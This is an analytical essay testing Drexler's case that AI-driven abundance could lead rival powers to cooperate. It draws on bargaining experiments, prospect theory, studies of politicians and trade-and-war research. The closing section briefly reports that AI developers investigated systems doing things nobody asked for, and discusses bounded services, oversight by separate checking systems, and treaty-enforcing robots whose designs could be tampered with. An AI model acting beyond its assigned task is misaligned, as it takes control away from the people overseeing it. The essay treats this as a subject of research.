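Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defence. He doesn't estimate their chances, but suggests multiplying the probabilities that each will be absent. If each has a 50% chance of being absent, given that the earlier ones are absent, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5%. A distributed outcome rules out a world government, which raises the minimum to 25% and makes the other two conditions more important.

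Coordination doesn't always require a ruler. Assadi describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved to the next spot each day. They watched one another and enforced the rules themselves. But they shared one stretch of coast, and a cheat could take only a limited number of fish. By contrast, a single colony ship that escaped an agreement on space could found a civilisation that nobody could catch. Hanson notes that property rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

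Enforcement would have to begin at the launch site, where several powers could each inspect the others' factories and stop a suspicious ship. Assadi also mentions "treaty bots", robots that rivals would build together to enforce their agreements. The rivals would need to be sure nobody had tampered with the design. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write harmless-looking code for a device that inspects nuclear warheads, and the winner's code made the device accept objects containing very little nuclear material.

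A treaty strict enough to control expansion everywhere might count as a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense. No one party would rule if the signatories kept their own forces and the rest could punish any one of them. That balance would be harder to maintain if they pooled their forces under one command, because whoever captured the command would control everyone. Assadi warns that a global tyranny could be unusually stable, partly because its subjects could not see a better life elsewhere. Carlsmith accepts that constraining competition carries such risks, but still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of constraint.

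### Bounded services and competing owners

Drexler's bounded services avoid part of the problem. A translation service does not seek to reproduce and needs no income of its own. Its owner might run a million copies during a busy week and delete them afterwards, and their electricity would simply be a cost of translation. The services would claim resources for themselves only if people gave them rights to resources or built them to pursue their own goals. Services that keep to their assigned tasks could also help inspectors enforce limits on expansion.

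The owners of AI services can still compete. Suppose two companies earn 20% a year on their capital. One reinvests 90% of its earnings and grows by 18% a year, while the other reinvests half and grows by 10%. If the first company starts with 1% of their combined capital, it will have 99% in about 131 years. If faster AI-driven growth raised the return to 100%, this would take about 39 years. The owner who reinvests the most ends up with nearly all the capital, even if nobody reproduces and no AI service has goals of its own.

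Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* argues that a drive for resources is harmless as long as it can be satisfied only through voluntary exchange. It predicts that parties will support rules against force while each is small compared with the rest, but warns that these rules could break down if one party grew nearly as large as all the others combined. A company thriftier than its rivals could grow that large through ordinary trade. States could use taxes or ownership limits to stop a company within their borders, but stopping a state that grew the same way would require an agreement among states.

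## Experiments on how people and leaders choose between sure shares and gambles

Drexler's argument depends on people accepting a modest share of a vast total, and on leaders preferring that share to a gamble on dominance. Experiments can test both assumptions on a small scale. Economists have raised the stakes in bargaining games a thousandfold, and political scientists have given members of parliament the same risky choices as ordinary citizens.

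### Accepting a small share of a large sum

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people often refuse low ones because they find them unfair. If governments felt the same way about AI's benefits, the weaker side might reject a deal that made it 200 times richer.

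Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, tested whether such refusals persist when the stakes are very high. Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016), in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, describe the design. The experimenters recruited 458 people in eight Indian villages, and each person played once. Proposers rarely make very low offers, so the instructions told them why a responder might accept almost anything. With these instructions, 88% of offers were below 30% of the total. The table shows how often responders refused, among participants whose wealth the experimenters had not changed.

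| Sum to divide | Equivalent in pay | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| 20 rupees | 1.6 hours | 46% |
| 200 rupees | 16 hours | 36% |
| 2,000 rupees | 160 hours | 20% |
| 20,000 rupees | 1,600 hours | 0% |

*On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)*, a blogger's outline of the study, reports that participants refused one of 24 offers at the highest stake and more than a quarter at the second highest. These figures probably include participants with extra wealth. With only 24 offers, the true refusal rate at the highest stake could be as high as 21%, but the drop in refusals from the lowest stake is still large.

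This is good evidence for one part of Drexler's argument. A tenth of 20,000 rupees is a month's pay, and few people would give that up to punish a stranger's greed. According to Karagözoğlu and Urhan, Straub and Murnighan found a similar pattern with imaginary money. Their 45 participants wanted at least 20% of sums up to $100, but only 10.5% of a million dollars, which is almost exactly the share Drexler gives the weaker party in his example of an unequal deal.

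The result is less clear when the stakes rise by less. In a Slovak experiment by Slonim and Roth, the largest sum was worth 62.5 hours' wages. Inexperienced players behaved the same way at every stake, and differences appeared only as they repeated the game over ten rounds. Overall, players refused 17% of offers at the lowest stake and 9% at the highest. Governments dividing the gains from advanced AI might get only one round. Cameron, in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, offered Indonesians up to three times their monthly spending, and also found that responders accepted a given percentage more readily at higher stakes.

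Abundance might also change what the stronger side offers. In the Indian villages, proposers offered a smaller percentage as the total grew, but they had been nudged to be selfish. In an experiment in France and Romania without the nudge, offers moved towards an equal split when the stakes rose fiftyfold. People who think they have earned their position offer less. Offers fell at both low and high stakes when experimenters gave the proposer's role to the players who did better in a quiz. A country that had built the leading AI would presumably feel that it had earned its lead.

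Straub and Murnighan's participants also asked for more when they knew how much there was to divide. Twenty-nine of the 45 would accept a single cent when they did not know the total, but only 11 would when they knew it. Rivals might therefore find it easier to agree if they negotiate before anyone knows how large the gains will be.

The ultimatum game tests whether pride and resentment would ruin a good bargain, and at high stakes they mostly don't. It doesn't test greed or fear, because the responder has no chance of taking the whole sum and is not endangered by a proposer who gets rich. A state, however, may refuse a deal because it hopes to win or because accepting would mean living beside a stronger neighbour.

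### Poker players who could split the prize

Online poker comes closer to the choice between a sure share and a gamble. In a study that Karagözoğlu and Urhan also describe, Goldreich and Pomorski examined 1,246 tournaments with an average prize pool of about $80,000. Once nine or fewer players remained, any of them could propose dividing the money instead of playing on.

The players reached a deal in 31% of the tournaments. In another 34%, somebody proposed one but the talks failed, and in the rest nobody proposed a deal. The size of the prize pool had only a small effect on whether players proposed or reached a deal, and no significant effect among pools below $100,000.

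More than half of the attempts at a deal in the poker tournaments failed, even though a deal ended the game and left no chance of a later betrayal. This is discouraging for the idea that bigger prizes produce more agreement. But tournament poker players like to gamble, and playing on destroys none of the prize money. A war or an AI disaster could destroy nearly everything rivals are competing for, which gives them a stronger reason to settle.

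### Why a power that is falling behind may gamble

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to explain why people avoid some risks and seek others. Vieider and Vis (2019) explain in *Prospect Theory and Political Decision Making* that one of its central ideas is reference dependence. People judge an outcome by how far it is above or below a reference point, rather than by the total they end up with.

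In a simple version, a gain of *x* has the value *x*^*a* and a loss of *x* has the value −*λx*^*a*. If *a* is below 1, each further unit matters less than the one before, so a sure gain looks better than an even chance of twice as much. For losses, the same curve has the opposite effect. Losing twice as much feels less than twice as bad, so people will risk a bigger loss for a chance to lose nothing. The multiplier *λ* is above 1 because a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases.

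Suppose a country can either take 250 of Drexler's 1,000 units for certain or gamble on getting 500 or nothing. If it compares these outcomes with the half unit it has today, which is small enough to ignore, both 250 and 500 are gains, and it should gamble only if its chance of winning is above (1/2)^*a*. But if it had been counting on an equal share, which is 500 units, 250 feels like a loss, and the threshold drops to 1 − (1/2)^*a*. With *a* at 0.88, which Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the threshold falls from 54% to 46%. If *a* were 0.5, it would fall from 71% to 29%.

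This puts Drexler's footnote about viewpoint into a formula. He wants leaders to compare the future with what they have today, which makes almost any share an enormous gain. A power that is losing its lead may instead compare it with the position it used to hold, or the one it expected to reach. Two rivals can also have incompatible reference points. If one thinks it deserves 700 units and the other 500, any division of 1,000 leaves at least one feeling that it has lost.

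Loss aversion can also support Drexler's case. A country satisfied with what it has would be risking a painful loss for a gain it values less, so it should be more cautious than a purely rational gambler. The danger comes from powers that already see themselves as losing.

### What elected politicians do

Several teams have tested whether politicians, who take risky decisions for a living, are immune to these effects. They usually use a problem that Kahneman and Tversky invented. As described in Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren’t Better Decision Makers* (2014), a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. Under one programme, 400 of them die. The other has a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that everyone does. Another version describes the same programmes by the number of people saved, so the first saves 200.

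Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave the problem to 154 members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to 1,557 citizens of those countries. The study's *Supporting Materials* give the estimated share who chose the gamble.

| Description of the programmes | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 41% | 36% |
| Lives lost | 80% | 71% |

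The wording changed the share of politicians who took the gamble by 39 percentage points, about as much as it did for everyone else. Politicians also took the gamble slightly more often under both descriptions, but the samples are too small to be sure of that difference. Only 29 Israeli members took part, and the effect of the wording among them could be due to chance.

A leader who wants an agreement should therefore describe it as a gain over the present, and an opponent of the agreement can describe the same terms as surrender. But both programmes in the experiment save 200 people on average, so a slight preference for risk is enough to change the choice. The experiment doesn't show that a president would choose a 10% chance of victory over a generous settlement.

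Another task bears on whether leaders would abandon a race after they had spent money on it. Sheffer and colleagues told 382 politicians about a $500 million loan programme that had earned back less than it cost. Officials wanted another $100 million and projected that it would recover both the shortfall and the new money. Among politicians, 84% voted to continue, compared with 71% of citizens. Voting yes is sensible for anyone who believes the projection, so part of the gap may reflect politicians' greater trust in officials. Politicians also favoured policies presented as the status quo more strongly than citizens did. Drexler proposes a "late pivot", in which rivals keep competing for now and switch to verified defence when AI makes it feasible. By then, racing will be the status quo, and military planners will be able to project that a little more money will bring victory.

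Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, gave Dutch members of parliament choices with real payments and imaginary political dilemmas. The politicians departed from expected utility in the direction prospect theory predicts, but a little less than other people. *How politicians make decisions under risk* reports that politicians were less cautious than students about gains and less reckless about losses. *In a League of Their Own* reports that Dutch local politicians and students made largely similar choices.

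Linde and Vis found that votes mattered more than policy in setting the politicians' reference point, which is their most troubling result for Drexler. Suppose an agreement would make a country a hundred times richer over 20 years, but voters see it as a humiliation and turn against the government. The country's leader may then see the agreement only as a loss.

### Whether experiments on the public say anything about officials

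Most experiments use students or ordinary citizens because officials are hard to recruit. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared how the public and elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers, responded to the same experiments. After correcting for the number of tests, he found that the two groups differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons.

Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed this result but doubted that it meant much, because an experiment that affects neither group will make their responses look alike even if the groups differ. After setting aside placebos and other unsuitable tests, they found only 28 cases where the experiment significantly affected the public and 30 where it significantly affected elites. Elites differed significantly from the public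 in 19 of those 30 cases.

That last figure probably exaggerates the gap, because choosing cases where one group reacted strongly also tends to pick out chance differences. Guntermann and Lenz compared the groups' answers when nobody had tried to influence them, and found a correlation of 0.87. Officials and citizens seem to want similar things, but it is risky to infer from students how a national security adviser would respond to a new threat or offer.

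### Whether people mind a rival's gains

In an old folk tale, God offers a peasant named Vladimir any wish, on condition that his neighbour Ivan gets twice as much. Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes, so that Ivan will lose both. A government that was likewise willing to harm itself in order to harm a rival more would not be swayed by the prospect of abundance.

Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, looked for this attitude among 2,350 Americans. They described trade policies that would create the same number of American jobs, but varied whether the trading partner gained or lost jobs. People who saw relations between countries as a competition tended to prefer the policy that hurt the partner. Yeung and Quek (2022) ran a survey experiment during the US-China trade war and found that relative gains affect people's opinions even when both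 sides gain, which is the situation Drexler hopes for.

Such attitudes vary between countries. *How Much Is One American Worth?* compares representative samples of Americans and Canadians. Both groups valued their own country's jobs more than foreign ones, especially when they saw trade as a competition. Political Science Now's *In New APSR Article, Political Scientists Ask* reports that many Canadians would support a trade policy even if Canada lost some jobs. Canadians more often thought of trade as cooperation, so the way leaders talk about AI could affect these attitudes.

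In Mutz and Kim's experiment, American gains were the same however the trading partner fared, so participants gave up nothing by wishing it ill. Even a faint dislike of a rival's success would produce that answer. An experiment could measure how strong the dislike is only if participants had to give up some American gains to act on it.

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway surveyed 257 students, faculty and staff at Harvard's School of Public Health for *Is More Always Better?* (1998). Respondents chose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half chose the smaller income.

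Drexler's proposal asks for much less self-denial than that choice did, so the result is less damaging to it than it looks. By the earlier measure of how much a party cares about its standing, anyone who gives standing more than a third of the weight would take the $50,000, but a party would turn down a tenth of a thousandfold total only if it gave standing more than about 71%. Solnick and Hemenway's respondents gave up half their income for rank, whereas Drexler's weaker party would have to give up more than 99% of its possible resources. The survey's imaginary salaries also leave out the danger that a richer rival could invade.

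### A laboratory test of a shifting lead

A declining power may also have good reasons to gamble if its rival can't commit to being generous after growing stronger. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* tests this with a game based on Fearon's model. One player proposes a division of a resource, and the other accepts or fights. If they fight, both lose something and enter a lottery for the whole resource. The proposer's odds in that lottery improve later in the game, and Tingley varies the chance of another round.

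In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a longer future usually helps cooperation because cheaters have more to lose. Here it should make cooperation harder. Suppose A's chance of winning a fight will rise from 30% to 80% after the first round, and a fight costs each player a fifth of one round's resource. In the first round, A can offer B at most the whole resource, which is enough to keep the peace only if the chance of each further round is below about 45%. Above that, B can expect too many rounds in the weaker position and should fight at once.

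Tingley's participants, who played for money, behaved as the model predicts. Bargaining broke down more often when the game was more likely to continue, and the effect grew as the players gained experience. This can happen even when no one is spiteful or confused about the odds. Giving great weight to a long and prosperous future, as Drexler asks leaders to do, could therefore make a shift in power more dangerous unless the agreement also protects whichever side is about to fall behind.

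### Leaders who had more at stake

The stakes in the bargaining experiments were real money, at most about a year's pay. Even the poker players, some of whom competed for more than $1 million, could lose only money. Real leaders have decided whether to risk their countries, and often their own lives, but their circumstances were not randomly assigned.

Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam studied heads of government from 1875 to 2004 in *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (2014). Those who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were the most likely to start military disputes. One explanation is that service makes people comfortable with force, while combat also shows them the harm it does. Countries that expect trouble may also choose soldiers to lead them, which is hard to rule out with historical records. If the pattern is real,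 how a state responds to an offer of shared abundance will depend partly on who is in charge.

In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans asked why governments keep fighting wars they are losing. His main example is Germany in the First World War. The leaders of a moderately repressive regime could expect exile, prison or death after even a small defeat, and a catastrophic defeat could hardly make things worse for them, so they had reason to raise their war aims and try risky strategies. In the threshold formula for gambles, the sure amount is then worth no more to the leader than the fallback outcome, so any chance of victory justifies the gamble. The country's share of a thousandfold gain doesn't affect the leader's calculation.

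Goemans's argument suggests an addition to Drexler's proposal, that an agreement may need to be safe for the people who sign it as well as good for their countries. But a leader who shares in a boom is in a better position than one who has just lost a war, so leaders would probably take such desperate gambles less often if rivals negotiated before either was clearly beaten.

### Tabletop exercises on AI races

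Role-playing games can at least put players in the right situation. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams act as governments and technology companies and decide what to research, whom to trust and how fast to move as AI becomes more powerful. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on what the facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues stress that races between teams were destabilising and that international cooperation was important for avoiding catastrophe.

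The games let players discover problems that a payoff matrix leaves out, such as a company and its government wanting different things. They are weak evidence of how often leaders would choose restraint, because players risk nothing and may be curious about what happens if they race. The designers also decide how dangerous the AI is and how well one team can observe another. A better test for Drexler's purposes would have officials play the same scenario twice, once with reliable inspection and strong defences available and once without, to see whether those options change their choices.

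## Statistical and historical studies of trade and war

European writers argued from the 18th century onwards that trade and prosperity would make war irrational, and political scientists have tested this claim against two centuries of records. The claim is the closest precedent for Drexler's argument that abundance would give rivals a reason for restraint.

### From Montesquieu to Angell

The French philosopher Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that trade naturally leads to peace, because nations that trade come to depend on each other. Richard Cobden, an English manufacturer and politician, put the idea into practice by negotiating the Anglo-French commercial treaty of 1860. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) write in *Make Trade Not War?* that the two countries signed it to ease tensions between them.

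Norman Angell, an English journalist, gave the argument its best-known form in *The Great Illusion* (1910). He argued that conquest could no longer enrich a nation, because modern wealth depends on credit and contracts, which an invader would destroy by trying to seize that wealth. If a German army emptied the vaults of the Bank of England, the resulting panic would ruin German merchants too. He also pointed out that the bonds of Belgium and Norway sold for more than comparable German and Russian bonds, so investors evidently did not think a large army made a country's wealth safer.

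Angell argued that war would not pay, even for the winner, and that it might well come while governments believed otherwise. The First World War began four years later, and people have mocked him ever since for saying that war had become impossible, which he never said. The war left Britain and France deep in debt, so it hardly refutes his economics. But it is evidence against the idea that high costs will keep the peace. Britain was Germany's largest export market in 1913, and the two countries fought anyway. Their governments either misjudged the cost or cared more about something else, and governments offered a share of a thousandfold gain could do the same.

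Trade and war show no simple relationship over the longer record. Thoenig (2024), in *Trade in the shadow of war*, compares world trade with armed conflict since 1800. Both were high in the late 19th century, and both fell between the world wars. After 1945 trade grew quickly while conflicts became rarer, but conflicts did not clearly decline further during the trade boom of the 1990s. Military spending has tended to fall as a share of output as trade has risen, which is more consistent with Montesquieu's view that trade promotes peace, although Thoenig treats this only as a correlation.

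### Three ways prosperity might restrain states

War interrupts trade, so trade raises the cost of war. Thoenig reports estimates by the economists Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor that, between 1870 and 1997, war reduced trade between enemies by 85% and their trade with neutral countries by 12%. Both took about ten years to recover. Glick and Taylor also estimated that lost trade raised the cost of the Second World War to the countries that fought it by roughly a third, though most of the cost came from death and destruction.

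Development can also make conquest less profitable, as the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007). An occupying army can dig up ore and harvest wheat, but a software company loses much of its value if its staff leave. He adds that rich countries can send forces farther, so development may reduce fights over territory between neighbours without stopping rich states from using force abroad to change other governments' policies.

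Gartzke's other mechanism concerns financial markets. When a leader threatens a rival, investors may take their money out of the country. If the leader keeps up the threat despite these losses, it is probably not a bluff. This removes some of the private information that can lead rational states to fight.

The argument from abundance most resembles the argument about conquest. A country that could make almost anything from common materials and sunlight would gain little by seizing its neighbour's mines, though it might still want to steal the neighbour's AI models or destroy its chip factories. Abundance gives countries more to lose from war only if war would destroy it or shut the loser out of it. If two countries buy nothing from each other, they have no trade to lose. A government can show resolve through financial markets only if investors are free to move their money elsewhere, so a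 government that owned its country's data centres and factories could not signal resolve to its rivals in this way.

### What the main statistical studies found

Most studies record, for each pair of countries in each year, whether the two had a "militarised dispute", which can be anything from a display of force to a war. They then estimate how trade affects the chance of a dispute, allowing for influences such as distance, alliances and military strength. Researchers count disputes because wars are rare. States have fought fewer than 150 wars with each other since 1815, by the usual definition of at least 1,000 military deaths. Most of the evidence is therefore about threats and skirmishes rather than war between great powers, which is the subject of Drexler's argument.

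Using data from 1950 to 1985 on neighbouring countries and pairs that included a major power, John Oneal and Bruce Russett found in 1997 that countries that traded more with each other tended to be more peaceful. Russett, Oneal and Davis (1998) added shared membership of international organisations to the analysis in *International Organizations and Militarized Disputes*. They estimated that two otherwise average neighbours had a 9.3% chance of a dispute in any year, falling to 6.5% if their trade with each other was one standard deviation higher relative to the economy of the less dependent country. This effect was almost as large as that of making both countries fully democratic, but it was only marginally significant. The evidence for it was stronger once they controlled for how long each pair had been at peace.

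The same analysis suggests that distributing power more equally could make disputes more likely. In the average pair, one country was 163 times as powerful as the other, and the yearly chance of a dispute was 9.3%. If the two were equally powerful, the chance rose to 12.3%. Very unequal countries may be at peace only because the weaker one gives way, which is what Drexler wants to avoid, but several equal powers would not have that reason for peace.

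Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, used data for 1870 to 1938 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about trade. Low to moderate dependence reduced disputes, but extensive ties made them more likely, whether or not the two countries depended on each other equally. She found no effect on wars, but her data included only 14 wars, compared with 270 disputes, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect.

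Gartzke studied the years from 1950 to 1992 and measured financial openness by how few restrictions a country placed on foreign exchange and capital. He found fewer disputes among countries with open markets, high development and similar interests, and concluded that these factors explained the peace that others had credited to democracy. If he is right, peace may depend as much on the kind of economy that produces abundance as on the amount of abundance.

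### Reverse causation and other reasons the results conflict

Merchants avoid places where they expect trouble, so countries on good terms would trade more than hostile ones even if trade did nothing for peace. A dispute can reduce trade even when nobody expects the two countries to fight. In 2002 and 2003, France opposed the American plan to invade Iraq, and trade between France and the United States then fell by about 9%, according to a study that Thoenig cites.

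In 2004, Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny tried to separate the effect of trade on conflict from the effect of conflict on trade by jointly estimating an equation for each. In the joint estimates, conflict reduced trade, but trade no longer reduced conflict.

This method needs an "instrument", a variable that affects how much two countries trade but has no other connection with whether they fight. Distance is a bad instrument because distant countries trade less and also have fewer borders to fight over. *Simultaneity between Trade and Conflict* (Goenner, 2011) re-examined the work of Keshk and colleagues and argued that using an unsuitable instrument can be worse than using none. With instruments he considered suitable, Goenner found that trade reduced conflict and conflict reduced trade. Thoenig also finds the later evidence for a peaceful effect of trade convincing. But no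 direct test can prove that an instrument has no other connection with conflict, so the result always depends partly on the researcher's judgement.

Researchers also measure trade in different ways. Oneal and Russett compare the trade between two countries with the size of each economy, while Barbieri uses the partner's share of a country's total trade. By Barbieri's measure, a poor country that trades very little can look highly dependent on a neighbour if most of its trade is with that neighbour. Martin and colleagues add that Barbieri did not control for distance, although she did control for shared borders.

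In *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, Russett and Oneal (1999) defended the view that trade reduces conflict by repeating analyses that had challenged it, including a later one by Barbieri, on data from 1950 to 1992. They concluded that trade still reduced conflict. The difference in period probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since Oneal and Russett (2001) extended their data back to 1885 in *Causes of Peace* and still found that trade reduced disputes.

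### Trade with a rival and trade with everyone else

Martin and colleagues offer a reason why a world with extensive trade might not be peaceful. A country that buys from many others can do without any one of them. Trade between two countries should therefore make war between them less likely, while their trade with the rest of the world should make it more likely.

They tested this on data from 1950 to 2000 and then estimated what the risk of conflict in 2000 would have been if trade had stayed at its 1970 level. The table gives the yearly chance of a dispute between countries less than 1,000 km apart.

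| Trade in 2000 | Chance of a dispute |
|---|---|
| Actual trade | 4.46% |
| Trade within each pair at its 1970 level | 4.81% |
| Trade with other countries at its 1970 level | 3.41% |
| Both at their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

By this estimate, 30 years of globalisation raised the risk between close neighbours by 21%. For countries more than 2,000 km apart, it made almost no difference, so the result has little direct bearing on the United States and China.

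The evidence for trade's peaceful effect is also weaker than the evidence for its harmful effect. When Martin and colleagues followed the same pairs of countries over time, the harmful effect of trade with others remained, but the peaceful effect of trade within a pair disappeared. They attribute this to poor trade data from countries in conflict, and report that both effects hold when they use instrumental variables. One of these was Europe's tariff cuts for poor countries, which increased those countries' trade with the outside world for reasons unrelated to their disputes with neighbours.

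The economists Lee and Pyun, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Free Trade and Peace* (2019), studied the same period using 243,225 observations. Contrary to the previous study, they found that openness to trade with the rest of the world promotes peace, especially between distant countries. Both teams agree that trade between two countries reduces conflict between them, which is the result with the widest support.

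### Expectations of future trade

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that leaders care less about present trade than about the trade they expect. A country that depends on imports has good reason to keep the peace if it expects them to continue, but if it expects a rival to cut them off, the same dependence gives it a reason to fight while it still can.

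Suppose a country gains *G* if trade stays open, loses *C* if its rival cuts it off, and thinks trade will stay open with probability *e*. Its expected value from keeping the peace is *eG* − (1 − *e*)*C*. If *G* is 10 and *C* is 20, this value is positive only when *e* is above two-thirds. A country that expects trade to stay open and one that fears a cutoff could have the same trade today, so current trade figures would not show which was more likely to attack.

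Japan in 1941 is the clearest example. It bought about 80% of its oil from the United States, which cut off supplies that summer, and it attacked Pearl Harbor in December. Copeland also applies the idea to 1914, when German leaders feared that rival empires would cut Germany off from markets and raw materials. On this reading, they were afraid because Germany had a large trade to lose.

Copeland draws on 40 historical episodes involving major powers, which lets him examine what leaders expected. But leaders usually had several motives, and historians disagree about which mattered most. The statistical support is weaker. Russett, Oneal and Davis included the recent trend in trade, which leaders might use to predict future trade. Pairs of countries whose trade was rising had fewer disputes, but this association was no longer statistically significant after controlling for how long each pair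 had been at peace.

If Copeland is right, the prospect of abundance could affect rivals long before the abundance exists. In the example, raising *G* to 1,000 and leaving *C* at 20 would make peace worthwhile even if the country thought its chance of sharing in the boom was only 2%. This is the most favourable case for Drexler's hope. But the loss from being excluded from an AI boom could be far greater than 20, because exclusion might leave the country at the mercy of whoever controlled the technology. If *C* were also 1,000, peace would be worthwhile only if the country thought it had at least a 50% chance of being included. A government's statements about access to AI could therefore matter more at this stage than how much wealth AI has produced.

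### Dependence as a weapon

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how states exploit trade and financial networks. These networks tend to develop hubs that nearly everyone uses. A state with legal power over a hub can use it to watch others (the "panopticon effect") or shut them out (the "chokepoint effect"). For example, after the September 11 attacks, the United States used records from SWIFT, the main messaging network for banks, to trace terrorist funding. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under Western pressure.

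AI depends on several such chokepoints. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, including some products made elsewhere with American technology. China has its own chokepoint because it refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets in motors, missiles and many other products.

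In April 2025, during a tariff war, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earth metals. Some foreign car factories soon stopped work for lack of magnets made with them. In October China announced that companies abroad would need permission to export many products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths, and President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. After he met Xi Jinping at the end of that month, China suspended the October rules for a year but kept the April licences. The United States suspended a new rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue.

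This episode gives some support to both sides of the argument about trade. Each country could do the other serious harm, and they backed down within weeks, as Montesquieu might have expected. But their dependence on each other had also given them the means to make threats, and both had a new reason to develop their own supplies.

Supporters of chip controls can also reply that selling chips to a rival, unlike selling it wine or wheat, helps it build better AI and perhaps better weapons, even as it makes the rival more dependent. The rival would have more to lose from a war but also a better chance of winning it. Refusing to sell avoids that danger, but in Copeland's terms it lowers *e*, because the rival would then expect to be excluded from whatever AI makes possible. A government that restricted chips while promising to share the eventual abundance would have to explain why the rival should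 believe the promise.

### Abundance without dependence

Trade restrains two countries from war because each needs something the other has. Abundance produced at home would not create that dependence and might end it. If AI and robots let the United States refine its own rare earths and let China make its own advanced chips, both countries would be richer, and neither could hurt the other by cutting off trade.

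Thoenig's model can give a rough idea of what this might do to the risk of war. It estimates the chance *s* that negotiators will settle a serious dispute between two equally matched countries before it becomes a major war:

*s* = [(2*α* + *τ*₁*B* − (*α* − *τ*₂)*M*) / *η*]²,

with a maximum of 1. Here *α* is the share of productivity each country would lose in a war. *B* adds together the share of each country's spending on traded goods that goes to the other, and *M* does the same for goods from everywhere else. War would raise the cost of trade by *τ*₁ between the two enemies and by *τ*₂ with other countries. Finally, *η* measures how uncertain each side is about the other. Thoenig takes *α* to be 8%, *τ*₁ 46.1%, *τ*₂ 2.6% and *η* 16.3%, and in 2018 *B* was 8.6% and *M* 37.8% for the United States and China. The next table shows what happens to *s* if their trade changes.

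| United States and China | Chance of settling a serious dispute |
|---|---|
| Trade as in 2018 | 100% |
| No trade with each other, other trade unchanged | 73% |
| No trade with each other, third countries supply the missing goods | 69% |
| No foreign trade at all | 96% |
| No foreign trade at all, and war does half as much damage | 24% |

Ending trade between the two would put them at about the level Thoenig calculates for India and Pakistan. In this model, complete self-sufficiency would be less dangerous than replacing a rival with other suppliers, because self-sufficient countries would have no trade with neutral countries to cushion their losses from a war.

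The last row is a problem for Drexler's proposal to build defences strong enough to protect every major power, because defences that limited the damage would also lower the economic cost of war. He could answer that they would leave an attacker with nothing to gain, which is not accounted for in the model. The model also excludes nuclear weapons and treats economic cost as each government's only concern. The 100% in the first row is therefore far too optimistic as a forecast. Thoenig's figure for Russia and Ukraine in 2018 was 94%, and Russia launched a full-scale invasion four years later.

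Trade may also restrain countries in ways that the formula doesn't capture. Exporters who would lose their foreign customers in a war have a reason to lobby for peace. Trade agreements bring officials together regularly, which gives them practice in negotiating and helps each side judge the other. Thoenig also cites evidence from China that nationalism weakened in regions where foreign trade grew. A company whose robots make everything for the home market has no customers in the rival country to lose, and its government has fewer reasons to meet with the rival's officials.

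Rivals could create dependence on purpose. Martin and colleagues describe preventing another world war as the main objective of European trade integration. Two AI powers could similarly agree that each would make certain chips or machines for both, even at a slightly higher cost. But France could not have replaced Germany's coal mines in a few months, whereas a country with highly capable AI might build a substitute factory soon after deciding to break the agreement. The dependence would last only until one side could quickly replace what the other made, and the ability to build almost anything at home, which abundance depends on, would make such replacement easier.

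## Observations of deployed AI systems as services and as agents

Drexler's hopes for abundance assume that AI services can do the world's work without becoming agents with their own aims. In 2019 he could support this assumption only with theory and a few early products. By late 2026, companies were selling AI systems that work for hours without supervision, and OpenAI and Anthropic had published investigations of cases where their systems did things nobody had asked for.

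Five features would show that a system fits Drexler's model. Three come from his account of a service. The system has a task with a recognisable end, such as fixing one fault in a program, and a limited budget of time, money and access. Its underlying AI model also stays the same while it works. The other two features come from the agency architecture. People choose among plans before anything important happens, and separate systems look for faults in those plans.

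### Systems built from many parts

Drexler thinks the development of AI has supported his view. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he writes that systems with several components have become dominant, and that "agentic" products mostly organise work on particular tasks. He cites a 2024 observation by Berkeley AI Research that such compound systems increasingly produced the best results.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes how a compound system might write a financial report. A coordinating agent asks one agent to find market news and company filings, another to extract the revenue figures, and another to run the calculations. The coordinating agent then writes the summary itself. Companies have also introduced shared standards that let agents find tools and pass work to one another. Developers still generally train a model,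 freeze it and release copies, as Drexler described in 2019.

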